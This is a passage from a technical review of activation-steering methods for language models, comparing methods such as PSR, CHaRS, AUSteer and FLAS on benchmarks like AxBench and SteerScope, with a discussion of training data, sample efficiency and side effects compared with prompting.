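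On instructions about format and language, the likelihood loss usually won. The table gives the percentage of answers that obeyed the instruction.

| PSR edit and loss | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, matching | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| One layer, likelihood | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, matching | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
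| All layers, likelihood | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |

For several of these instructions, the matching loss hardly fell during training, probably because one direction cannot reproduce the prompt's effect. Suppose an instruction moves one token's activation by (2, 0) and another's by (0, 2). Even with the ideal strength at each token, a single direction can remove only half of the total squared difference. An edit that matches the prompt's effect less closely can still work if it uses another direction that makes the right answer probable, and training on the likelihood loss optimizes for such a direction.

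In one of these cases, with edits at all layers of Gemma-2-9B, the matching loss, which trains for faithful imitation, had an advantage in coherence. The judge rated coherence at 95.1 out of 100 with the matching loss and 82.3 with the likelihood loss, while accuracy was almost the same.

A single edit can't follow some instructions, whichever of the two losses it is trained with. Five of the twelve formatting types take an argument, such as the number of sections, and a single edit trained for "use sections" can't represent the number the user asked for.

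### How much does the gate add?

Heyman and Vandeputte also trained fixed vectors using the same losses, layers and data, so the comparison isolates the effect of the gate. The table gives the AxBench overall scores for the layer 20 concepts.

| Edit and loss | 2B, fixed | 2B, gated | 9B, fixed | 9B, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, likelihood | 0.504 | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| One layer, matching | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
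| All layers, likelihood | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.757 | 0.827 |
| All layers, matching | 0.783 | 0.871 | 1.053 | 1.120 |

Adding the gate raised the score by 0.04 on average over the eight pairs, while moving from one layer to all layers raised it by 0.25. A gated edit got the best score, 1.120, but fixed vectors at every layer reached 1.053 with the same loss. At one layer of the 9B model, the gate gave no improvement with the matching loss.

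On the 9B model, the choice of loss also mattered more than the gate, with matching scoring 0.23 to 0.30 higher than likelihood in all four comparisons. On the 2B model, matching scored lower in three of the four. Heyman and Vandeputte don't explain the reversal. The smaller model follows steering prompts less well, so its activations may be less useful to imitate, but the score of 0.871 for gated edits at all layers shows that imitation can still work on that model.

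The gate may affect the quality of the answer more than how well it expresses the concept. On the 9B model, the gate raised the judge's instruction rating by 0.13 to 0.22 in all four comparisons and changed the concept rating by at most 0.06, as expected from an edit that skips many tokens. On the 2B model, the instruction rating rose in two comparisons and fell in two.

The test on character traits shows a larger effect at a single layer. These are trait ratings out of 100 for the matching loss, at the coherence that prompting reached:

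| Edit | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, fixed | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, gated | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, fixed | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, gated | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

This comparison is fairer than most because it holds coherence equal. The gate added 9 to 25 points with edits at one layer, but its effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5 with edits at all layers.

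One reason may be that the model itself makes a fixed edit depend on the context. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the distance between each edit's effect on the activations and the prompt's effect, divided by the size of the prompt's effect. A value of 1 means the edit is no closer to the prompt than making no edit. A fixed vector at layer 16 scored above 1 at that layer but below 1 in later layers. By layer 26, the tokens it changed most had started to resemble those the prompt changed most. Later layers seem to redistribute the edit's effect, which would reduce the need for a gate.

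On formatting instructions, under the likelihood loss at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a gated vector reached 66.1% and a fixed one 13.4%, compared with 11.4% for the unsteered model. This gap may reflect how easily each edit reaches a useful strength as well as the value of varying the edit with the context. The researchers kept $\alpha$ at 1 for both, and earlier experiments showed that plain vectors trained at that strength can be almost useless. A gate multiplies its weights by the large numbers in an activation, so small changes to the weights can produce a strong edit, whereas a fixed vector has to grow entry by entry.

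### Blending several directions

A gate cannot help if the direction itself should change. Abdullaev and colleagues address this with CHaRS, which computes a direction for each kind of context and blends them:

1. Split the activations without the concept into $K$ clusters with centres $a_i$, and those with the concept into $K$ clusters with centres $b_j$.
2. Match the clusters by optimal transport, which gives each pair a weight $P_{ij}$. Nearby clusters get most of the weight.
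3. For a new activation $h$, average the shifts $b_j - a_i$, giving more weight to clusters whose centre $a_i$ is close to $h$.

The edit is

$$\Phi(h) = h + \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,k(h, a_i)\,(b_j - a_i)}{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,k(h, a_i)}, \qquad k(h, a) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h - a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly a cluster's influence fades with distance. With $K = 1$, this is the difference of means again.

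In the example with two kinds of text, the matching links (0, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 4) to (0, 6). If the travel cluster has a weight of 0.9 for an activation near (0, 0), the activation's shift is $0.9 \times (2, 0) + 0.1 \times (0, 2) = (1.8, 0.2)$. This is close to the right shift for a travel text, which is (2, 0). The method doesn't need a label for the kind of text.

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, the affine edit that fits a slope and an offset for each number. Both edited the layers in sequence to reduce toxicity:

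| Model | Toxic answers, % (unsteered / Linear-AcT / CHaRS) | Perplexity on Wikipedia (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.93 / 0.67 / 0.53 | 14.40 / 14.62 / 15.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.80 / 1.93 / 1.23 | 9.17 / 9.32 / 9.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43 / 1.80 / 1.03 | 10.13 / 10.36 / 10.61 |

CHaRS left less toxicity than Linear-AcT on all three models, but it raised perplexity two to five times as much, so the lower toxicity may just reflect stronger steering. The absolute increases in perplexity are small, but we can't tell from the table whether CHaRS would still leave less toxicity if both methods raised perplexity equally.

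A test on the image generator FLUX.1 avoids this problem because the researchers varied the strength of both methods. When they steered pictures towards a cyberpunk style, CHaRS kept more of the original content at a given level of style. They also showed pairs of pictures to 44 people, who preferred CHaRS for style in 54% of cyberpunk pairs and 79% of sketch pairs. So the evidence for using several directions is better for images than for text.

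Abdullaev and colleagues gave each cluster its own variances, which lets the edit stretch activations as well as shift them, but this did not improve results further. They suggest there was too little data to estimate the variances well.

### Editing only selected numbers

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, propose AUSteer, which edits at most 100 individual numbers inside the model. They start from the fact that a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix, and each number $x_i$ scales one column:

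$$Wx = \sum_i x_i\,W_{:,i}.$$

Changing $x_i$ changes how much of column $i$ is added to the output. Different columns promote different words, so a vector that changes every $x_i$ mixes useful and harmful effects.

AUSteer selects the numbers by counting. For each contrastive pair, it checks whether $x_i$ is higher on the good answer or the bad one. If $r_i^+$ and $r_i^-$ are the shares of pairs that go each way, the method ranks all numbers by the larger share and keeps the top ones. Counting makes layers comparable even though activations grow with depth. The edit is then

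$$x_i \leftarrow (1 + \gamma_i)\,x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\,r_i^+ & \text{if } r_i^+ > r_i^- \\ -\alpha\,r_i^- & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a number that is higher on the good answer in 90% of pairs is multiplied by 1.9, and one that is lower on the good answer in 80% of pairs is multiplied by 0.2.

The size of AUSteer's edit depends on the context because it is proportional to the current value, but the multipliers are the same for every input. AUSteer is therefore a restricted affine edit, with slopes on a few numbers and no offsets. It can move negative values in the wrong direction. If a number averages −3 on good answers and −4 on bad ones, AUSteer increases its magnitude because its average is higher on good answers. This turns −3.5 into −6.65, which is further from the good-answer average.

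Feng and colleagues tested the selection idea separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using yes-or-no questions and one attention head, whose output is 128 numbers. The unsteered model answered 70.5% of the questions correctly. Steering the whole head raised this to 73.7%, and steering only number 84 raised it to 74.5%. Steering four helpful numbers together scored higher still, and adding two harmful ones lowered the score.

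This supports the claim that a full vector contains harmful parts. The 0.8-point lead over the whole head is less informative, because number 84 was the best of 32 the researchers tried, so part of the lead may be luck. In an example question whose correct answer was "yes", steering number 84 made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. Pushing the model towards "yes" can raise accuracy on such questions without improving how it reads them.

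### Moving in many small steps

All the edits so far jump from the old activation to the new one. A flow moves the activation a little, computes a new direction from where it has arrived, and repeats. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, write their version, FLAS, as a velocity $v$ that depends on the activation, the time $t$ and a description $c$ of the concept. With $N$ steps and a total time $T$, the update is

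$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v\!\left(h_k,\ \frac{kT}{N},\ c\right), \qquad k = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

$T$ plays the role of strength. If the velocity is the same everywhere, the steps add up to a fixed vector times $T$.

As an invented example, suppose the velocity is (1, 0) while the first number is below 2 and (0.5, 0.5) otherwise. With $T = 3$ and three steps, the activation (1.5, 0.6) moves to (2.5, 0.6), then (3, 1.1), then (3.5, 1.6). A single step of length 3 would move it straight to (4.5, 0.6). Smaller steps let the path turn when the activation enters a region where the velocity points in a different direction.

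ODESteer also follows a differential equation in several steps. According to Jin and colleagues, it handles one attribute at a time and needs examples with and without that attribute. FLAS needs only positive examples and learns one velocity function for thousands of concepts.

FLAS computes its velocity with a *FlowBlock*, built like one extra layer of the model. At each step, the block adds a code for the current time to the activations, lets them attend to the encoded concept description, lets each token attend to earlier tokens, and applies a feed-forward network. Training uses the language-modelling loss and draws $T$ at random between 0.5 and 2. A second, smaller loss penalises velocities that point in the same direction for different concepts.

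FLAS adds computation during generation, whereas a fixed vector adds almost none. With three steps, FLAS made each token take 1.52 times as long on Gemma-2-2B and 1.39 times as long on Gemma-2-9B, though Jin and colleagues had not optimised their code for speed.

### Generating an edit from a description

A user of FLAS can type a new concept and steer towards it without training anything. HyperSteer also allows this, but its edit is less flexible. Its network reads the prompt and a steering instruction and produces one vector, which the model adds at every token, so the edit changes with the prompt but not from token to token.

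Jin and colleagues give these AxBench scores, where "new" concepts are ones that the network did not see in training:

| Method | 2B, trained concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, trained concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS's performance also drops less on new concepts. FLAS trains 98 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model. HyperSteer's network, a modified copy of the whole language model, has 2.6 billion and 9.2 billion, so parameter count can't explain FLAS's lead.

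The two methods were not tested under the same conditions, however. Jin and colleagues copied HyperSteer's scores from its own paper. HyperSteer's list of new concepts is not public, so they tested FLAS on their own list of 100. They also allowed FLAS up to 256 tokens per answer, twice the limit in the original AxBench. On the other hand, FLAS used $T = 2$ for every concept, while most of the older methods used a separate strength for each. These differences probably can't explain the gap of 0.407 on new concepts for the 2B model, but they could much more easily explain the gap of 0.094 on trained concepts for the 9B model.

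On the 9B model, HyperSteer scores 1.091, compared with 0.892 for the best single vector trained separately for each concept with RePS. Both methods add the same vector at every token, so HyperSteer's network, which learned from many concepts, found better vectors than separate training did.

### Which parts of FLAS matter?

To find out where the score comes from, Jin and colleagues changed one part at a time and tested each version on the same 100 new concepts with Gemma-2-2B:

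| Version of FLAS | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Standard: one block, three steps | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Four steps | 0.981 |
| Five steps | 1.011 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| Two blocks | 1.009 |
| Three blocks | 0.996 |
| No attention between tokens | 0.969 |
| No feed-forward network | 0.955 |
| No penalty for similar velocities | 0.932 |
| No access to the concept description | 0.109 |

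Varying the number of steps is the most informative of these tests, because every step reuses the same weights and so adds no parameters. Going from one step to three gave a gain of 0.178, while extra blocks, which do add parameters, gave none.

Three passes through a block also make the network deeper, and depth can help even if the path through activation space doesn't matter. A version with three different blocks and a single step would help separate the effect of depth from that of the path, but every test that added blocks kept three steps.

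The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The versions with three, four, five and ten steps should perform about equally, yet their scores range from 0.981 to 1.020. Removing attention between tokens lowered the score by 0.046, only slightly more than that range. Jin and colleagues report this loss as statistically significant, but their test accounts for differences between concepts, not between training runs. Even without this attention, the edit still differs between tokens, because each activation already contains information about earlier text.

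Jin and colleagues conclude from the paths FLAS learned that effective steering requires curved edits that vary between tokens. In their ten-step version, the early steps pointed in a direction shared by many concepts, and the later ones turned towards a region specific to the concept. In the standard version, the total edits at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.294, where a fixed vector would give 1. These measurements show that a flexible method varies its edits when it can, but not that effective steering requires this variation. Heyman and Vandeputte's fixed vectors at every layer of Gemma-2-9B are a counterexample, since they scored 1.053 without varying between tokens.

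The number of training concepts made at least as much difference as the number of steps. Jin and colleagues trained the same architecture on between 9 and 16,000 concepts, and its score on new concepts rose as the number increased. The score was still below 0.762 with about 1,900 concepts, so going from there to 16,000 added more than 0.25, compared with 0.178 for the two extra steps. When training concepts were scarce, a longer flow time recovered part of the shortfall. A vector trained for one concept learns from only that concept's 72 positive examples, so the gap between its benchmark score and that of FLAS reflects the extra training data as well as the more flexible edit.

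## Which training data work, and how much is needed?

FLAS scored much higher on new concepts when Jin and colleagues trained it on more concepts, so training data can matter as much as the form of the edit. Data also differ in kind. Any set of examples about the Golden Gate Bridge includes other content, and a method can learn that too.

### What the examples contain besides the concept

As a simplification, suppose that an activation is the sum of three parts: $x$ for the subject of the user's request, $w$ for the writer's style and, in texts about the bridge, $c$ for the concept. The difference of means is then

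$$\delta = c + (\bar x_+ - \bar x_-) + (\bar w_+ - \bar w_-),$$

where the bars are averages, and plus and minus mark texts with and without the bridge. The difference in subject disappears if both groups answer the same instructions. The difference in style disappears if one writer produces both groups. More examples of the same kind reduce chance differences but leave systematic ones in place.

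The table shows what each kind of data could look like for the bridge.

| Data | Example | What can leak into the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pairs of free-form responses | Two bread recipes, one of which compares the crust to the bridge | Effects of forcing the bridge in, such as odd transitions |
| Unpaired free-form responses | A recipe that mentions the bridge, and a plain answer about tax | Baking as opposed to tax, and the styles of two writers |
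| Multiple-choice answers | "Which would you rather visit?", answered once with the letter for the bridge and once with the letter for the Eiffel Tower | The letter, and the act of choosing |
| Opposite instructions before one question | "Always mention the bridge" and "Never mention the bridge" | The wording of the instructions |
| Positive examples only | Answers that all mention the bridge | Everything the answers share, including length and tone |
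| Unlabelled text, for SAEs | Web pages, a few of which mention the bridge | Whatever usually appears with the bridge, such as fog or San Francisco |
| Many concepts at once, for networks that generate edits | Thousands of descriptions, each with responses that show the concept | Habits common to all the responses, and confusion between similar concepts |

Even when one model writes both responses to each instruction, as in the SteerScope pairs of Yang and colleagues, the two aren't perfectly matched apart from the concept. Under the template for the positive response, the text may relate to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", while under the template for the negative response it should be a natural answer that never mentions the concept. A direction from these pairs can therefore contain some incoherence as well as the concept, which may add to the loss of fluency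 under steering, though SteerScope does not test this.

### Responses written by another model

Synthetic responses are easy to produce, and they supply texts that the model under study would almost never write, such as a bread recipe that keeps mentioning suspension cables. Their drawback is that, depending on the objective, training can also pick up the writer's style. A difference of means cancels that style if both halves of each pair have the same author. The language-modelling loss also rewards copying the style when it is computed only on positive examples, as it is for LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning in SteerScope.

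A preference loss compares both responses in a pair, so learning a style they share lowers it less than it lowers a language-modelling loss. This may partly explain why RePS usually beats language modelling, although nobody has tested this by changing the writer of the responses.

Another solution is to let the model under study write the examples, as Heyman and Vandeputte did for personas and formatting. The examples are then in the model's own style, but they include only behaviour that a prompt can already produce.

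### Multiple-choice answers and the letter problem

Multiple-choice questions make matched pairs easy to write and results easy to score. The researcher usually appends each of the two answers to the question in turn, records the activation at the answer token, and averages the differences.

The steering vector can also include the effect of the answer letter. Suppose that choosing the bridge moves the activation by $b$, and that answering A instead of B moves it by $a$. A question that lists the bridge as A gives the difference $b + a$, and one that lists it as B gives $b - a$. If the bridge is option A in 70% of the questions, the average is $b + 0.4a$, so the vector also pushes the model towards the letter A. Using equal numbers of both kinds of question cancels $a$.

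Balancing the letters solves only part of the problem. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such vectors on individual questions in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. On many datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs away from the target answer, which they call *anti-steerability*. How a question presented the target answer, such as A or B, or "yes" or "no", explained much of the variation between inputs. The models favoured particular answer tokens even when the training data were balanced. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B-Chat also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen-14B-Chat.

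An average effect can hide how often a steering vector hurts. A vector that strongly helps on 55% of questions and mildly hurts on 45% looks successful on average, but its chance of helping on any one question is only slightly better than even.

### Seven ways to present the same questions

A natural response to Tan and colleagues' result is to look for better training prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested seven kinds. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets on the personality and attitudes of AI assistants, including one on preferring ten dollars now to a hundred dollars in a week. Each training prompt contained the question and at least one of three additions:

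- the answer token, appended to the question
- an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour
- five worked examples that show the behaviour or its opposite

Three additions can be combined in seven ways. For each combination and dataset, the researchers computed a mean difference from 250 questions and added it at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat with strength 1. The method, layer and strength stayed the same, so only the data changed.

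They scored the result on 500 other questions by the model's raw scores, called logits, for the two answer tokens. If $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the logits of the target answer and the other answer, the effect of steering is

$$\Delta = (\ell_+ - \ell_-)_{\text{steered}} - (\ell_+ - \ell_-)_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

An effect of 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 2.7, and a negative effect means that steering backfired.

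All seven kinds of prompt had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Steering backfired on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the kind of prompt. The rate varied far more with the behaviour being steered, from 3% to 50% on individual datasets.

For the same questions, vectors from different kinds of prompt had pairwise cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. The most similar vectors came from prompts that combined an appended answer with instructions, worked examples or both.

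*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis that extends this work, compares the prompt types more closely. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others, with many correlations above 0.8. The correlations were much lower for individual questions. The vector from worked examples alone often helped on different questions from the other vectors, so vectors with similar average effects aren't necessarily interchangeable.

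The tie between the seven prompts is uncertain because a fixed strength of 1 may suit some vectors better than others. Braun also notes that all the test questions had the same format, which may have favoured vectors trained on prompts in that format.

### Agreement among the training differences

If the kind of prompt matters so little, something else must decide whether a vector works. Braun and colleagues found that they could predict success from the training activations. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$ and $v$ the average of all $n$ differences. They measure agreement as the average cosine similarity

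$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i \cdot v}{\|d_i\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The differences pointed in much the same direction as the vector on the six datasets that were easiest to steer, but many were nearly at right angles to it on the six hardest. Across all 36 datasets, closer alignment with the vector was associated with larger effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

A second predictor was how well the activations separate along the vector. The researchers projected both groups onto the line through their means and divided the distance between the means by the typical spread:

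$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

For the two clouds used earlier, with centres 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1, $d'$ is 2. A developer can easily compute both measures before steering to identify vectors that may be unreliable.

Steering strength may partly explain the link between agreement and effect size. When differences disagree, they partly cancel in the average and leave a short vector. In Braun's thesis, individual differences were about twice as long as the vector on the easiest datasets and more than four times as long on the hardest. At strength 1, the harder behaviours therefore got a weaker push relative to the typical difference between their two answers. Strength explains the rate of backfiring less easily, because lengthening a vector doesn't usually reverse its effect.

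Braun concludes that the unreliable behaviours have no single linear direction in the model, and that better training data probably can't fix this. The first conclusion doesn't follow from low agreement alone, because the letters in the question format can lower agreement even when the concept is linear. Suppose the bridge has a constant direction $b$, and the letter's effect $a$ is at right angles to $b$ and twice as long. With balanced letters, the average difference is exactly $b$, but each individual difference, $b + a$ or $b - a$, has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it, and the two kinds have a similarity of −0.6 with each other. In the earlier paper, Braun and colleagues do mention unsuitable training data as a possible explanation.

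Agreement among the training differences is also a poor guide to choosing between kinds of prompt. Adding instructions made the differences agree much more, but the resulting vectors steered no better. Every pair uses the same two instructions, so part of the difference is constant whether or not it represents the behaviour. Agreement can help to compare behaviours that share one prompt format, the setting in which it was tested as a predictor.

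### How many pairs does an average need?

Agreement also determines how many pairs a difference of means needs. Let $r$ be the typical length of an individual difference divided by the length of the true average. If the pairs are independent, the average of $n$ differences has a cosine similarity with the true direction of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (r^2 - 1)/n}}.$$

The table applies this formula to the values of $r$ that Braun found, about 2 for the easiest datasets and about 4 for hard ones.

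| Pairs | Easy behaviour, $r = 2$ | Hard behaviour, $r = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Braun's measurements fit this pattern. For most of the 36 datasets, vectors from random subsets of 100 pairs had a similarity above 0.9 with the vector from all 500 pairs, and subsets of 150 pairs raised this above 0.95. Vectors converged faster for behaviours that were easier to steer. When the prompts included instructions and no appended answer, ten pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95 on most datasets.

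Similarly, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, report diminishing returns at around 80 examples. They also found that contrastive vectors worked reliably only on inputs like those that produced them, so beyond about 80 examples, adding different kinds may be more useful than adding more of the same.

A vector can be stable without being good. If the bridge is option A in 70% of the questions, the average converges to $b + 0.4a$, and more questions drawn the same way won't remove the $0.4a$ term.

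### Vectors from a single example

In the formula, a vector from one pair has a similarity of only 0.25 to 0.50 with the average direction, so most of its length is unrelated to the general behaviour. Turner and colleagues still changed sentiment with the single pair "Love" and "Hate". Such a vector can work if later layers mostly ignore its irrelevant parts, or if the two prompts differ in little except the concept. Short, carefully chosen prompts are more likely to meet this second condition than two full responses are.

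Training on the output avoids much of this random variation, because directions that don't affect the response get no gradient. But with only one training response, the loss doesn't separate the features that matter from the rest. If that response is a recipe about the bridge, a vector that reproduces the whole recipe gets a lower loss than one that only brings up the bridge.

According to Braun, the sentence vectors of Subramani and colleagues reproduced their target sentences almost perfectly. But success on the training sentence is no evidence that a vector generalises, and a user who wants the model to mention the bridge in many different answers needs one that does.

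### Small training sets in SteerScope

To measure sample efficiency, Yang and colleagues trained each method on 6, 12, 36, 72 or all 144 labelled examples per concept, where a contrastive pair counts as two, and calculated the share of the full gain that remained:

$$\text{Eff}(n) = 100\% \times \frac{\Delta O_n}{\Delta O_{144}},$$

where $\Delta O_n$ is the rise in overall score over the unsteered model after training on $n$ examples. The test covered 50 concepts with ten instructions each, and the researchers computed the ratio only for methods with a full gain of at least 0.1.

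On Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means and HyperSteer kept a fairly large share of their effect with few examples. PSR at all layers, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more data to approach their full results. Most methods improved with more examples, though not always steadily.

However, a high share of a small gain is still small, so the next table shows the gains themselves with 24 examples and with all 144.

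| Method | 2B, 24 examples | 2B, 144 examples | 9B, 24 examples | 9B, 144 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.785 | 0.844 | 1.062 | 1.028 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.628 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 1.180 |
| LoReFT | 0.534 | 0.877 | 0.587 | 0.917 |
| HyperSteer | 0.251 | 0.584 | 0.714 | 0.913 |
| RePS vector | 0.202 | 0.633 | 0.583 | 0.879 |
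| PSR, one layer | 0.128 | 0.321 | 0.469 | 0.935 |
| LoRA | 0.392 | 0.798 | 0.095 | 0.690 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.103 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.576 |
| FLAS | 0.053 | 0.615 | 0.171 | 0.854 |
| Difference of means | 0.027 | 0.219 | 0.209 | 0.346 |

The two sets of gains come from different SteerScope tests, so they are only roughly comparable. The test with 144 examples covers only text concepts, and the model samples its answers at random. In the test with 24 examples, the model always picks the most probable token. Prompting and the SAE feature chosen by label don't use the training examples, so their scores can be used to estimate the effect of changing the test. Each method's score differs by at most 0.06 between the two tests, although other methods may be more sensitive to the change.

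With 24 examples, PSR at all layers had the highest gain of any activation method on both models. It needs more data to reach its best result, but a user with few examples would still do better with it than with a difference of means. PSR also learns from a written steering prompt that describes the concept, so the examples are not its only source of information.

The advantage of the difference of means in sample efficiency also depends on the model. With 24 examples, the method kept about 60% of its gain on the 9B model but only about 12% on the 2B model. LoRA kept 14% of its gain on the 9B model and about half on the 2B model.

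HyperSteer and FLAS both train one network on all concepts, yet on the 9B model HyperSteer kept 78% of its gain and FLAS kept 20%. Sharing a network across concepts is therefore not enough for a method to work with little data. HyperSteer starts from a pretrained network, which may help it interpret a description of the bridge after seeing few examples.

### Fewer examples can also mean less training

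Methods that learn by gradient descent may need more data partly because a smaller dataset gives them fewer updates. The SteerScope settings for ReFT-r1 are three passes through the data in batches of six. On a single GPU, that makes 72 updates with 144 examples, 12 with 24 and 3 with 6. If the researchers kept these settings for the smaller datasets, ReFT-r1 had almost no chance to learn from six examples, however informative they were. This doesn't affect the difference of means, which needs no updates.

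Yang and colleagues chose the steering strength using the full data and kept it for smaller datasets. A vector from six examples may need a different strength, so part of a method's drop in performance could come from using the wrong one. Keeping the number of updates constant and choosing the strength again for each dataset size would show how much of the drop is due to having less data.

### Does it matter which examples are drawn?

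A different set of 24 examples of the bridge might have produced a better or worse vector. To measure this variation, Yang and colleagues trained every method on five different subsets of 24 examples per concept. They kept the starting point of training the same and removed randomness from the answers. For each concept, they calculated the standard deviation of the gain across the five subsets, then averaged the results over concepts.

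These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Average gain | Standard deviation between subsets |
|---|---|---|
| PSR, all layers | 0.628 | 0.119 |
| LoReFT | 0.534 | 0.124 |
| LoRA | 0.392 | 0.100 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.375 | 0.161 |
| HyperSteer | 0.251 | 0.092 |
| RePS vector | 0.202 | 0.080 |
| FLAS | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| Difference of means | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.009 | 0.090 |
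| Difference of means with shuffled labels | −0.017 | 0.034 |

Relative to its average gain, PSR at all layers is the most consistent, with a standard deviation of about a fifth of that average. The difference of means varies less in absolute terms because it hardly steers, and the version with shuffled labels varies almost as little. Relative to its average gain, the difference of means is much less consistent, with a standard deviation larger than that average.

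An SAE feature chosen by its label needs no training examples, so its result doesn't change between subsets of the data. Choosing the feature by how well it detects the concept does require examples, and different subsets can lead to different features. On this model, choosing by detection made the results vary more and lowered the average gain from 0.027 to 0.009.

With LoReFT, the training examples alone could shift a typical concept's score by 0.12. Variation of this size matters to someone who wants to steer towards one concept, but much less for ranking methods. If the variation is independent across concepts, averaging over 50 concepts reduces it to about 0.02.

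### Changing only the data

Few comparisons vary only the kind of training data. One by Braun and colleagues does, but it covers only multiple-choice questions, one model and one steering method, the difference of means.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of unpaired and paired texts for open-ended answers comes from two separate tests of the difference of means at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The method scored 0.322 with unpaired examples in AxBench, and it gained 0.346 over the unsteered model with contrastive pairs in SteerScope's English test. The tests also differ in their concepts, the author of the examples and how they choose the steering strength, so the small gap doesn't show that pairing is useless, but it does make a large benefit from pairing less likely for this method.

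A direct test would train the same vector with the same loss on three datasets: unpaired texts, pairs from one outside model, and pairs written by the steered model. Each dataset should have the same number of examples and its own search for the best steering strength. Neither AxBench nor SteerScope includes such a test, so the case for contrastive pairs in open-ended steering still rests mainly on the argument that they let fewer unwanted differences into the vector.

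## Does activation steering beat prompting and fine-tuning once side effects count?

The best activation methods, such as PSR at all layers, now beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, but that score includes only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. When Yang and colleagues included all eleven side-effect metrics, no activation method on either Gemma-2 model expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without greater composite side effects.

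### What PSR gains and loses

At the strength with the best overall score, PSR at all layers raised the 9B model's concept rating by 1.30 points, with a composite side effect of 0.12 (an average loss of 12% of a metric's range). On the 2B model, the gain was 1.20 points and the composite side effect was 0.11.

One method *dominates* another if it has both higher concept expression and a lower composite, meaning less damage. Neither PSR nor prompting dominates the other, because PSR expresses the concept more strongly but does more damage. The choice depends on how much damage a user will accept for stronger expression of the Golden Gate Bridge concept.

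The next table gives the judge's ratings from SteerScope's English test, which covers 50 text concepts. Each number is the change from the unsteered model's rating, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | 2B, concept gained | 2B, relevance lost | 2B, fluency lost | 9B, concept gained | 9B, relevance lost | 9B, fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
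| Prompt with a fixed sentence | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 | 1.225 | 0.389 | 0.130 |
| RePS vector | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 | 1.387 | 0.663 | 0.142 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 and 15 concepts) | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.096 | 0.860 | 0.527 | 0.207 |
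| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |

The first row is the baseline called "prompting" in the main comparison.

On the 9B model, PSR lowers relevance by about 10% of the scale and fluency by about 5%. For the composite to reach 0.12, the other nine metrics must have worsened by about 13% on average. This estimate is rough because the composite covers more concepts and different instructions, but it suggests that most of PSR's damage to this model is to abilities and safety behaviours that AxBench doesn't test.

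### Where fine-tuning stands

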